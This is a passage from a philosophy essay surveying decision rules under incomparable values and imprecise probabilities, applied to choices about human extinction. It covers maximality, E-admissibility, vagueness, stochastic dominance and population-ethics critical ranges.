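Under maximality, a single function that ranks two options differently from the others can block a comparison between them, however strongly the others favor one option. In an essay competition on the unawareness argument, Vinding proposed instead that one option can be better justified than another to some degree. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the essay's sample formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the table, making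 survival more likely is worth between −1 and 6 relative to doing nothing, which is worth 0. The formula gives 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, so there is a fairly strong reason to make survival more likely even though the functions rank the two options differently.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objects that the formula violates independence, because its result can change when we add the same background consequences to both options. In the example, suppose humanity already has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and we score each option by its whole expected value instead of its advantage over doing nothing. The value of doing nothing then ranges from −8 to 48, and the value of making survival more likely ranges from −9 to 54. The formula now gives only 0.04, although the choice is the same. With other numbers, the preference can even reverse. A better formula might avoid this, but Clifton also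 doubts that the ends of the ranges are clear enough for us to say which option has the higher degree of justification.

Another approach is to weight the probability functions by how plausible they seem and average them. DiGiovanni asks where the weights would come from. Equal weights give different results depending on how we describe the problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of both is then between 0.01 and 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.41. But if we take the midpoint for each step first, we get 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Weights based on judgment avoid this difficulty, but the judgments may be as unsettled as the probabilities were. This is a good reason not to invent weights without a basis, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence against a function. If that evidence is strong enough, the function should not be in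 the set.

### Is a precise best guess required?

Some critics reject sets of probabilities altogether. Schoenfield argues that if every requirement on belief derives from the pursuit of accuracy, imprecise beliefs can't be required.

1. Take any imprecise belief about whether a coin will land heads, and call its score r if the coin does land heads.
2. As a precise probability of heads moves from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads moves continuously from 0 to 1. So some precise belief also scores r.
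3. If the two beliefs scored differently when the coin landed tails, one would be at least as accurate in both cases and more accurate in one. Someone who thinks that each belief is the right response to some evidence cannot accept this.
4. So the two beliefs are equally accurate however the coin lands.

Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either the imprecise belief or the precise one. A stronger, related argument starts from the claim that, on plausible assumptions, an imprecise belief centred on 0.5 is never less accurate than a precise 0.5. If so, accuracy could never require a precise 0.5, even for a coin known to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who wants to base that requirement on accuracy should deny that imprecise beliefs are permissible.

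DiGiovanni objects to precise guesses because they are arbitrary, not because they are inaccurate. This objection survives Schoenfield's argument only if rationality requires more than pursuing accuracy. Schoenfield also notes that rejecting sets of probabilities does not commit us to a precise number for everything, because it may be indeterminate how confident someone should be. Such indeterminacy would resemble vagueness about value and might leave unsettled whether an option is permissible.

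Lewis defends best guesses by pointing out that precise forecasts about geopolitics do better than chance, and infers that guesses about which actions do more good should also be better than nothing. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has tested forecasters on the far future, where errors in the third decimal place could decide which option looks better. Soares also defends best guesses, arguing that we have to act anyway, so we bet on something whether or not we name a number. But a person can choose between two options for reasons other than their total consequences, so the choice need not reveal a hidden estimate of those consequences.

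Even if everyone must have a precise best guess, the exchange rate may remain imprecise. In the table, a best guess of 0.65 for p makes survival worth 45 at λ = 1 and 11 at λ = 2, so making survival more likely is better than doing nothing on both valuations. With a best guess of 0.5, the two options are incomparable. Making survival more likely is better on both valuations only if p is above four sevenths, or about 0.57.

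## Is an option permissible whenever no alternative is better?

Incomparable outcomes make an option permissible only under a rule that connects value to action. The extinction examples used maximality, which forbids an option only if a single alternative is better than it. Sen defended maximality for incomplete rankings of value, and the statistician Peter Walley defended it for imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one valuation or probability function.

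The two rules agree when there are only two options, because unless an option is worse than the other on every valuation, it is at least as good on at least one. They can disagree when there are three options.

### An option that is never best

Suppose the only admissible exchange rates are 1 and 4 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. In the earlier example, making survival more likely then scores 54 at the first rate and −54 at the second, doing nothing scores 48 and −48, and making survival less likely scores 42 and −42. Maximality permits doing nothing, because neither alternative is better at both rates. E-admissibility forbids doing nothing, because it is best at neither rate, but permits both making survival more likely and making it less likely, because each is best at one rate.

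A rule that only compares options in pairs cannot give this verdict. According to Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), a rule is pairwise if and only if it meets two conditions. An acceptable option must stay acceptable when other options are removed, and an option that is acceptable in each of two menus must be acceptable in the combined menu. Maximality meets both conditions, but E-admissibility violates the second. It permits doing nothing when the only alternative makes survival more likely, and when the only alternative makes survival less likely, but not when both alternatives are available.

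This is less erratic than it sounds. E-admissibility still satisfies what Stewart calls path independence. People can divide a menu into parts, discard the unacceptable options from each part, choose from what remains, and end up with the same acceptable options as if they had considered the whole menu at once. The verdict also changes for a reason. Doing nothing is the right choice at some exchange rate when only one alternative is available, but at no exchange rate when both are.

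How good that reason is depends on what the valuations are. If each is a candidate for the correct exchange rate, doing nothing is a mistake whichever candidate is correct. But if the incomparability is real, no rate is correct, and the set of valuations is only a way of recording which outcomes are better than which, so it is unclear why an option must be best on one of them to be permissible. A defender of maximality can say that doing nothing is wrong only if some alternative is better, and that no alternative is better here.

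E-admissibility can also be too strict about compromises. Reducing future suffering scored 48.8 and −44.8, which is not best at either rate, so E-admissibility forbids it along with doing nothing and permits only the two policies that change the probability of survival. This is hard to accept, because reducing suffering comes fairly close to the best option at both rates. If every rate between 1 and 4 is admissible too, E-admissibility permits reducing suffering, which is best from about 2.1 to 3.1. So E-admissibility is plausible only if the set includes intermediate valuations. Including them does not change what maximality permits in this example, because an option that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between.

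A rule more lenient than maximality fails for a different reason. Stewart discusses this rule, which the philosopher Martin Peterson suggested without claiming it was correct. Under it, if two options are incomparable and one is permissible, so is the other. A well-run programme to prevent extinction might be incomparable with hastening extinction, which might in turn be incomparable with a slightly more wasteful version of the programme. If the well-run programme is permissible, the wasteful one would be too, even though it is worse than the well-run one.

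### Tossing a coin

Someone could also toss a fair coin and make survival more likely on heads and less likely on tails. The expected value of the toss is the average of the two policies' values, which is 48 at a rate of 1 and −48 at a rate of 4. Doing nothing has the same value at each rate, so the toss is not better, and maximality still permits doing nothing.

That result depends on the symmetry of the example. Suppose both active policies also cure some sick people, which is worth 5 units on every valuation.

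| Option | Value at a rate of 1 | Value at a rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Make survival more likely and cure the sick | 59 | −49 |
| Do nothing | 48 | −48 |
| Make survival less likely and cure the sick | 47 | −37 |
| Toss a coin between the two active policies | 53 | −43 |

The coin toss is better than doing nothing on both valuations, but neither active policy is. Maximality therefore permits doing nothing only for someone who has no coin. E-admissibility forbids it with or without a coin.

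More generally, the two rules permit the same options when the range of exchange rates is unbroken and includes its ends, and people can randomise in any way they like among a finite number of options. Since almost anyone can randomise, maximality is stricter in practice than it first appears. But in the example, the person knows before tossing the coin that, however it lands, it will select a policy that is no better than doing nothing. It is odd that tossing the coin should still be better than doing nothing, so the argument from mixtures is not a decisive reason to forbid doing nothing.

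A recent objection to maximality uses a choice with the same structure. Suppose the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, and someone can support a pause, oppose it or ignore the question. Supporting it is best at 0.65 and opposing it is best at 0.45, so maximality permits all three. The objection is that this verdict depends only on the two extremes, and is the same as for someone whose probability is exactly 0.5, even though most of the range favours a pause.

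To see what maximality leaves out, suppose supporting a pause is worth 1 if a pause would reduce the risk and −1 if it would not, and opposing it is worth the opposite. Supporting it then has an expected value between −0.1 and 0.3, opposing it between −0.3 and 0.1, and ignoring the question 0. Ignoring the question is never the only best option, and it ties for best only at a probability of 0.5. But tossing a fair coin to decide which side to join also has an expected value of 0 at every probability, so the option of tossing a coin gives no reason to forbid ignoring the question.

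Maximality doesn't completely discard the lean in the evidence, either. Supporting a pause becomes better than opposing it if it has another advantage worth more than 0.2, whereas opposing it would need an advantage of more than 0.6. For someone at exactly 0.5, any advantage would make the option that has it better. The objection is right that the lean makes no difference when nothing else is at stake.

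### Rules that look at the worst case

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to DiGiovanni, recommends comparing how badly each option might turn out, rather than asking which option does best on every probability function. In its example, a sick person's worst outcome with medicine is a long and painful hospital stay, and the worst outcome without it is death. But the essay finds that the worst case for AI development is about equally bad with or without a pause, because misaligned systems come into use whether or not responsible developers stop. It then suggests asking how far practical precautions could improve each worst case, though this does not settle the choice either.

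Decision theorists have more exact versions of the idea. Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value, across the whole set, is highest. Minimax regret first calculates how far each option falls short of the best one on each valuation, and then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With the original three policies and exchange rates of 1 and 4, the four rules give different verdicts:

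| Rule | Make survival more likely | Do nothing | Make survival less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| E-admissibility | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Γ-maximin | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Minimax regret | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Γ-maximin requires hastening extinction, because that policy's lowest score is −42, compared with −48 and −54 for the others. This would surprise most people who call for caution about human extinction. But the result depends on giving extinction a score of 0 at both rates. If doing nothing scores 0 at both rates instead, each of the other policies scores 6 at one rate and −6 at the other, and Γ-maximin requires doing nothing. The two ways of scoring agree about every comparison between outcomes, so nothing of ethical importance has changed.

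Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences between options. Doing nothing falls short of the best option by 6 at each rate, while each of the other policies falls short by 12 at one of them, so minimax regret requires doing nothing. But that result depends on measuring value in units of happiness. If we use units of suffering instead, every difference at a rate of 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. The largest shortfall is then 3 for making survival more likely, 6 for doing nothing and 12 for making survival less likely, so minimax regret requires trying to save humanity. Cautious rules require a way to compare losses on different valuations, and people who think there is no precise exchange rate have no obvious way to make that comparison. Maximality and E-admissibility don't require it, since they compare scores only within a single valuation.

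Another difficulty for the precautionary principle is Stewart's proof that it is inconsistent with the modest idea that, other things equal, it is better for bad outcomes to be less likely. In Stewart's version of the principle, an act is unacceptable if it is more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe, and neither act is ruled out if catastrophe is equally likely on both. Suppose that two policies each carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The first has a 60 per cent chance of a poor future and a 30 per cent chance of a flourishing one, while the second has a 30 per cent chance of a poor future and a 60 per cent chance of a flourishing one. Both are acceptable under the principle, but only the second should be, because it makes flourishing more likely.

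Peterson had proved an earlier version of this result, and critics replied that the principle was meant for cases where outcomes are incomparable. Stewart's proof does not assume that all outcomes are comparable, so this reply fails. A defender could more easily drop the part of the principle about equal risks, as Stewart acknowledges. The rest of the principle still requires a line between catastrophes and other outcomes. In the extinction example, the two valuations place this line differently, because survival is the bad outcome at a rate of 4.

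### When "better" is vague

If the gaps in betterness are only vagueness, as Broome believes, it may be indeterminate whether hastening extinction is wrong, which is a weaker conclusion than that it is definitely permissible.

Broome shows the difference with two choices on successive days. Sartre's student can stay with his mother or leave for Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. This is definitely worse than leaving by the safer route would have been. If staying is truly incomparable with both ways of leaving, each of his choices was definitely permissible, and Broome cannot find a satisfactory explanation of where he went wrong. Rabinowicz would say that the two choices express circular preferences, which nobody is permitted to have. Broome answers that the student may have changed his mind overnight.

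Vagueness can explain this, because on every sharpening of "better", either the safe route was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous route. So it is definitely true that one of the student's choices was wrong, even though there is no fact about which. Someone makes the same kind of mistake if they choose to do nothing rather than run an efficient programme to prevent extinction, and later choose a wasteful version of the programme over doing nothing.

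Similar reasoning applies to the three policies. Suppose the exchange rate is vague, with 1 and 4 as its only sharpenings, and that on each sharpening it is wrong to choose anything other than the best option. Doing nothing is then wrong on both, so it is definitely wrong, although neither alternative is definitely better. The philosopher Susanna Rinard proposed a general rule of this kind for imprecise probabilities. On her rule, an act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. So under vagueness, the E-admissible options are those that are not definitely wrong, and some of them may not be definitely permissible.

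| How outcomes and actions relate | Making survival more likely, or less likely | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real incomparability, with maximality | Both definitely permissible | Definitely permissible |
| Real incomparability, with E-admissibility | Both definitely permissible | Definitely wrong |
| Vagueness, where it is wrong to choose anything but the best | Indeterminate for both | Definitely wrong |
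| Vagueness, where it is wrong only to choose something definitely worse | Both definitely permissible | Definitely permissible |

If every rate from 1 to 4 is a sharpening, doing nothing ties with the other policies at a rate of 2.5. It is then no longer definitely wrong under E-admissibility or under vagueness, although it is permissible on only that one sharpening.

Vagueness can also leave only one option definitely permissible. Suppose that survival is better than extinction on some sharpenings and exactly as good on the rest. Choosing survival is then permissible on every sharpening, while choosing extinction is permissible only on those where the two are equally good.

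Deriving a definite permission to hasten extinction from vagueness requires an extra rule that only definitely worse choices are wrong. Williams describes moves of this sort in *Indeterminate Oughts*. For example, a duty to keep promises might lapse whenever it is borderline whether someone has broken one. Williams doubts that such rules could remove all indeterminacy about what people ought to do. It is permissible to take a little blood from someone and impermissible to take nearly all of it, but no single drop seems to mark the boundary. "Definitely worse" may also have borderline cases. And someone who thinks extinction may well be worse has no obvious reason to always give the benefit of the doubt to the person who wants to cause it.

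### Acting when there is no fact of the matter

People who face such a choice still have to do something. Williams therefore separates what someone objectively ought to do from the "decision ought", which is meant to give advice people can follow. In one of his examples, a person with a bag of goods can turn left to an arts charity or right to a homeless charity. The person knows how much good each would do, but there is no fact about how much art is worth a night's shelter. The exchange rate between happiness and suffering raises the same problem.

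One approach treats indeterminacy like ordinary uncertainty. Someone who divides their confidence equally between rates of 1 and 4 values the future at 0, the average of 60 and −60. The three policies then tie, so all are permissible. But the smallest extra benefit from one of them would break the tie, whereas Chang thinks that hard choices usually remain hard after a small improvement. Williams has a different worry about the best-known theory behind this approach. On that theory, vague words have sharp boundaries, which we cannot know because slight changes in how people talk would move them. But the boundary of "permissible" does not seem to move in this way, since two communities with very different moral standards appear to disagree about what is permissible, not merely to use the word for different things.

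Another approach accepts that neither "this is permissible" nor "this is impermissible" is true in a borderline case. The most natural rule for acting on this view is that people may do anything that isn't definitely impermissible. In practice, this would let them either save humanity or end it when neither is definitely impermissible. Williams objects with a story about a bower bird, which collects blue things. Someone has promised to bring the bird something blue, and can take either a blue spoon or a fork on the border between green and blue. Taking the fork isn't definitely impermissible, so the rule allows it, but surely the person should take the spoon.

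The example is a serious objection to the idea that anything not definitely wrong is good enough. It also reveals a small fault in maximality. If value depends only on keeping the promise, the fork is as good as the spoon on the sharpenings that count the fork as blue, so the spoon is not better on every sharpening. The fix is to count one option as better than another if it is worse on no sharpening and better on at least one. Maximality then forbids taking the fork, but its verdicts on the three extinction policies stay the same, because each policy is better than each of the others at some rate.

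Williams thinks that theories on which truth comes in degrees handle the spoon and the fork more easily, since taking the spoon is permissible to a higher degree. Broome also believes in degrees of permissibility, but his way of grading them doesn't help with extinction. On his account, one act is more permissible than another if it is permissible on every sharpening on which the other is, and on some further ones. Making survival more likely is permissible at rates up to 2.5, and making it less likely is permissible at rates from 2.5 upwards, so neither is more permissible than the other.

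In an earlier account, *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) argues that rational people settle the indeterminacy by an arbitrary choice, which then restricts their later choices. Sartre's student might settle on a sharpening that ranks staying above the safe route. That sharpening also ranks staying above the dangerous route, so he could not leave the next day without going back on his choice. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams applies the theory to conflicts between values and argues that it explains the features Chang finds in hard choices.

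For the extinction policies, this means settling on an exchange rate and acting on it consistently. Someone who settles on 2 must try to make survival more likely, and someone who settles on 3 must try to make it less likely. Only someone who settles on exactly 2.5 may do nothing. The account makes it rational for some people to work towards extinction, but not definitely permissible, because their arbitrary choice of rate doesn't change what "better" means.

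The philosopher Tom Dougherty has suggested that people can resolve moral indeterminacy together, through promises, consent and conventions. A binding agreement never to cause extinction deliberately could make an attempt to do so definitely wrong, even if it remained indeterminate whether extinction was worse than survival. The attempt would be wrong because it broke the agreement, so this solution again requires giving up the rule that a choice is wrong only if its outcome is worse.

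## Can incomparable outcomes be reconciled with sound choice under risk?

People can only choose policies that make survival or extinction more likely, so anyone who thinks the two outcomes are incomparable also needs a way to compare prospects. The examples so far rely on calculating each option's expected value separately on every valuation. Some defenders of incomparability reject that method and permit options that it forbids. Critics have proved that incomparability conflicts with two principles about risk that are both hard to give up.

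### A dollar in one of two boxes

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items, A and B. As with the two careers, adding a dollar to either item improves it but does not make it preferable to the other.

Someone else tosses a coin to decide which of two opaque boxes gets A and which gets B, and hides the result. A second toss decides which box gets the dollar, and the person sees it go into the right-hand box. They may take one box.

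| Choice | A is in the right-hand box | B is in the right-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right-hand box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take the left-hand box | B | A |

The person may clearly take the right-hand box. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out Hare's arguments about whether the person must take it. The argument for a free choice is that the person knows they would have no preference if they could look inside the boxes, and it seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of oneself. The argument against is that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and the person knows of no reason to take the left.

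Hare also compares the two-box game with one that has a single box, which contains A or B depending on a coin toss. The person can take the box with or without a dollar, and plainly ought to take the dollar. As in the two-box game, they are choosing between an even chance of A or B with a dollar and the same chance without one. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, they must also take the right-hand box in the two-box game.

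Hare leans towards this conclusion and calls the resulting theory prospectism. It permits an option if and only if the option has the highest expected utility on some coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences. This is E-admissibility, with each way of filling the gaps treated as a valuation. The right-hand box has higher expected utility on every valuation, because a dollar improves both A and B. Bader and Rabinowicz also judge options by their prospects.

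Bales and colleagues instead defend a principle, Competitiveness, that permits an option if its outcome will be no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out. Taking the left-hand box meets this condition. Schoenfield and the philosopher Ryan Doody have defended similar views.

### Two policies with the same risk of extinction

Suppose an asteroid will wipe out humanity unless someone deflects it. It is equally likely to be solid rock or loose rubble, and nobody can find out which in time. A costly method works only on solid rock, and a cheap one works only on rubble. The cheap method leaves money to relieve some people's pain before the asteroid arrives, and that relief is worth 5 units on every valuation. As before, survival is worth 60 at an exchange rate of 1 and −60 at a rate of 4, and extinction counts as 0.

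| Policy | If the asteroid is rock | If it is rubble | Expected value at a rate of 1 | Expected value at a rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly method | Survival | Extinction | 30 | −30 |
| Cheap method and pain relief | Extinction after pain relief | Survival and pain relief | 35 | −25 |

The cheap method has the higher expected value at both rates, so maximality forbids the costly one. Competitiveness permits the costly method, even though it carries the same risk of extinction and relieves nobody's pain, because the two methods' outcomes are incomparable whether the asteroid is rock or rubble. If it is rock, the costly method leads to survival and the cheap one to extinction after pain relief. If it is rubble, the costly method leads to extinction and the cheap one to survival with pain relief.

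The outcomes would be incomparable even if the pain relief were worth 59 units, almost as much as the entire future is worth at a rate of 1. It is hard to believe that anyone could permissibly forgo so much when the chance of extinction is the same either way.

This permission is also fragile. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the asteroid misses Earth. If it does, humanity survives whichever method people chose, and the costly method turns out worse because it left pain unrelieved. Competitiveness then no longer guarantees that the costly method is permissible. Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle attractive, on which people must choose an option that is certain not to turn out worse when some options meet that condition and others don't. On that principle, the costly method becomes impermissible because of a one-in-a-billion possibility that has nothing to do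 with the merits of either method.

Ranking policies in a similar way can also produce a cycle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a rule that ranks one option above another if the first does better in some circumstances and never does worse. Their example can be adapted to three policies and three equally likely circumstances.

| Policy | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
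|---|---|---|---|
| X | Survival and pain relief | Extinction | Survival |
| Y | Survival | Survival and pain relief | Extinction |
| Z | Extinction | Survival | Survival and pain relief |

X does better than Y in circumstance 1 and is incomparable with it in the others, so X is preferable to Y. In the same way, Y is preferable to Z and Z is preferable to X. Yet all three policies offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

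In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory for people with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it forbids ranking an option lower when it never does worse. Intransitive preferences expose people to exploitation over a series of choices. Doody doesn't accept prospectism either. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, he defends it against the complaint that it can require an option that is certain not to turn out better, but argues that it has worse problems.

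### Why only the chances should matter

Consider two bets on a fair coin. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but everyone should prefer it, because it offers an even chance of $4 or $2 rather than $3 or $1. It stochastically dominates the second, meaning that for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to lead to something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that this test still applies when some outcomes are incomparable.

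The cheap method passes the test. Both methods have a 0.5 chance of an outcome at least as good as extinction without pain relief, and a 0.5 chance of one at least as good as survival without pain relief. But only the cheap method has a chance of an outcome at least as good as extinction with pain relief, or one at least as good as survival with pain relief.

One reason to accept the test is that rearranging equally likely circumstances shouldn't change how good an option is. Suppose the costly method worked on rubble instead of rock. The chances would be the same, but the cheap method would now be better whatever the asteroid was made of. Someone who permits the costly method in the original case must think it matters whether that method works on rock or on rubble.

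Bales and colleagues accept that the pattern can matter, but object that prospectism applies to the two boxes only if the chances are perfectly balanced. If the roll of a die gave A a five-in-six chance of being in the left-hand box, prospectism would permit either box, because some ways of filling the gaps rank A far above B. But this depends on allowing arbitrarily extreme valuations. With exchange rates of only 1 to 4, the cheap method is better as long as the probability of rock is between about 0.46 and 0.54. Outside that range, the policies differ substantially in their risk of extinction, and some valuations count extinction as bad while others don't, so it seems right that the policies are incomparable.

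Their objection to treating the dollar as a decisive reason is stronger. They imagine two boxes, each with a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. If a coin landed heads, both boxes also contain a suit. The right-hand box has an extra dollar, but on heads the left-hand box has both the casual voucher and the suit, a combination the person far prefers to everything else. The right-hand box looks better if the items are counted separately, but the left-hand box is clearly better, so reasons do not always add up item by item. In the asteroid example they do, because the pain relief is worth 5 units whether or not humanity survives.

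Francis and Gustafsson reply to the argument that people should defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives A plus a dollar if a coin lands heads and A alone if it lands tails, and another gives the reverse. A person choosing between them should be indifferent now, even though they know they won't be once they see the coin. So people should not adopt every attitude they know they would have with full information, and anyone who wants to adopt a lack of preference on that basis has to explain why it differs from other attitudes.

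They also offer a positive argument, which uses a third outcome that is worse in every respect than both incomparable ones. For extinction, this could be a bleak future with no happiness and more suffering than survival would bring. The columns below are again equally likely.

| Gamble | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survival | Extinction | Bleak future |
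| 2 | Bleak future | Extinction | Survival |
| 3 | Extinction | Bleak future | Survival |
| 4 | Extinction | Survival | Bleak future |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping the bleak future with another outcome. Survival and extinction are both comparable with the bleak future, so it shouldn't matter which of the two circumstances each outcome occurs in. A reasonable person is therefore indifferent between gambles 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. By transitivity, they are also indifferent between 1 and 4. Gambles 1 and 4 have the same outcome in circumstance 3, so we can ignore it. In the other two circumstances, both gambles give an even chance of survival or extinction, and they differ only in which circumstance leads to which outcome. If that difference doesn't matter, the costly method is only as good as the cheap method without pain relief, and adding the pain relief makes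 the cheap method better. Judging options by their prospects is the more plausible approach, and it removes the extra permissions that Competitiveness adds.

### The artist and the banker

Judging options by their prospects doesn't solve every problem, though. Tarsney and colleagues, whose paper has since been retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, show that two attractive principles about risk together rule out incomparability:

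- **Negative Dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as at least one possible outcome of the other.
- **Personal Good:** if everyone has the same probability of existing in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people better chances of a good life and everyone else equally good chances, then it is better overall.

"Better chances" in Personal Good means stochastic dominance, so the principle does not depend on any particular attitude to risk. Negative Dominance is also compatible with the case against Competitiveness. The cheap method can still be better than the costly one, because survival with pain relief is better than survival without it.

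Suppose the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable, and a small pay rise for the artist would not change that. A coin toss determines the lives of two people:

| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Artist | Banker | Artist with a pay rise | Banker |
| Second | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

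1. If two outcomes differ only in whether one person is an artist or a banker, they are incomparable, because the lives are. So an outcome with one artist and one banker is incomparable with two artists, and also with two bankers.
2. A small enough pay rise for one of the two artists does not remove the incomparability.
3. Neither outcome of Lottery 2 is therefore at least as good as either outcome of Lottery 1. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.
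4. In Lottery 1, each person has an even chance of being an artist or a banker. In Lottery 2 the chances are the same, except that the first person gets a pay rise if they become an artist. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the lives cannot be incomparable if both principles are true.

One possible objection to step 2 leads to a cyclic ranking. The objection is that two artists, one with a pay rise, are better than an artist and a banker, since the first person is better off and the second is not worse off. Let a⁺ and b⁺ be slightly better versions of the artist's life a and the banker's life b, and list the first person's life before the second's. By the same reasoning, (a⁺, b) would be better than (a, a⁺), which would be better than (b⁺, a), which would be better than (b, b⁺), which would be better than (a⁺, b). In each comparison, one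 person is better off and the other's two lives are incomparable.

The proof also applies to neutrality about new people. If we replace "banker" with "never exists", Lottery 1 produces one person for certain, while Lottery 2 produces either two people or none. The view that a world with such a person added is incomparable with the original world therefore conflicts with the same two principles. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to whole groups of people, so that it covers human extinction.

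### Which principle should go?

Suppose there are two possible human futures, one on Earth and one on Mars, with different people in each. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides which future comes about. In the second, it decides whether both come about or neither does, and if both do, one person is slightly better off than in the first lottery. Everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and the second is slightly better for one person, so Personal Good ranks it higher. But the second lottery has an even chance of leaving no future people, which cannot happen in the first.

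Someone who thinks, as Frick does, that humanity is valuable for its own sake has a good reason to reject this ranking. If that value is about the same whether humanity has one future or two, the "one or the other" lottery guarantees it. Personal Good does not take this into account, because it depends only on each person's chances considered separately, not on whether everyone disappears together.

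Egalitarians have a similar complaint. They may prefer a coin toss that leaves two people both well off or both badly off to a toss that makes one of them slightly better off and leaves the other with nothing. Personal Good requires the opposite preference. One can also doubt that a mere chance benefits anybody, since people live only the lives they actually get. Tarsney and colleagues report that Bader would give up Personal Good, but they reply that none of the familiar objections to it is obviously connected with incomparability. The value of humanity's survival also has no obvious connection with incomparability, but it matters in the cases where people invoke incomparability to defend indifference to extinction.

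Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability would more naturally reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson give a persuasive example. Suppose someone can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or accept an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values money and holiday in proportion to their amounts should therefore prefer the fixed package to the gamble, but Negative Dominance forbids this if they don't prefer the package to either of the gamble's possible results.

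Vagueness provides another reason to reject Negative Dominance. On sharpenings of "better" that rank the artist's life above the banker's, two artists with a pay rise are better than one artist and one banker. On sharpenings that rank the banker's life higher, two bankers are better. So on every sharpening, some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than some outcome of Lottery 1, though not always the same outcome. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that Negative Dominance seems compelling because people confuse it with the weaker requirement that each sharpening rank some outcome of the better lottery above some outcome of the other.

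This is a good defence of vague value, but vagueness may only leave it unsettled whether hastening extinction is wrong. Someone who believes in real incomparability can't explain the failure of Negative Dominance this way, because on their view no complete ranking is a candidate for the truth. They can still argue, as Francis and Gustafsson do, that the overall ranking of outcomes leaves out some considerations that favour a gamble.

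Defenders of incomparability who reject Negative Dominance must also give up the more lenient approach to the asteroid. That approach relies on a stronger principle, that a policy is better only if its outcome is at least as good as the alternative's in some circumstance. Any counterexample to Negative Dominance is also a counterexample to this principle. These defenders must therefore judge the asteroid policies by their prospects and forbid the costly method.

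Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) instead develops a theory that keeps both Negative Dominance and incomplete preferences. The theory has to weaken independence, the principle that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change how they rank. It therefore gives up the usual method of calculating expected values on each valuation. Tarsney and colleagues' result implies that it still can't combine incomparable lives with Personal Good unless it drops one of the other assumptions in their proof.

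There are also reasons to doubt the two principles even when every outcome is comparable. Tarsney and colleagues construct a pair of lotteries with no limit on how many people might exist. In the first, everyone who might exist has, if they exist, a two-thirds chance of a life at +1 and a one-third chance of a life at −1. In the second, these chances are reversed. Personal Good therefore favours the first lottery. But the first lottery always produces one more bad life than good, while the second always produces one more good life than bad. If total welfare is what matters, Negative Dominance implies that the first lottery cannot be better. So at least one of the two principles fails in cases like this. That weakens the proof, though a principle that fails when populations are unlimited may still hold in a case with only two people and a coin toss.

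### From a critical range to a single level

Lederman and colleagues use the same principles to show what form a theory of population must take. They start from the method in the asteroid table, formally called expected multi-utility. On this method, one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if its expected value is at least as high on every valuation. They note that this method follows from independence, transitivity and two technical conditions about how rankings respond to small changes in probability.

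They then add Personal Good and a few further assumptions. Any two outcomes with the same people are comparable, raising some people's welfare without lowering anyone's is an improvement, and it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. The result is the critical-range formula, extended to prospects:

Value of a prospect at critical level c = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability × total of (f(welfare) − c)

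Here f is a continuous function that rises with welfare and is the same on every valuation. It can give extra weight to people who are badly off. Each c in the range gives one valuation, as before.

A simple case shows why Personal Good has this effect. In one prospect, there is an even chance that one person or three will exist. In the other, the first person certainly exists, and a coin toss decides whether the second or the third joins them. Everyone who exists has the same welfare, and each person's chance of existing is the same in both prospects, so by Personal Good the prospects are equally good. On every valuation, the value of two people must therefore be exactly halfway between the value of one and the value of three, which means the third person adds as much value as the second.

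This rules out valuations that use average welfare, and theories on which extra lives add less value as the population grows. It also rules out absolute priority for preventing the worst suffering, because on every valuation enough slightly bad lives outweigh any terrible life. So anyone who accepts these assumptions and thinks that extinction is no worse than survival because new lives are neutral has to defend a critical range, including its greed.

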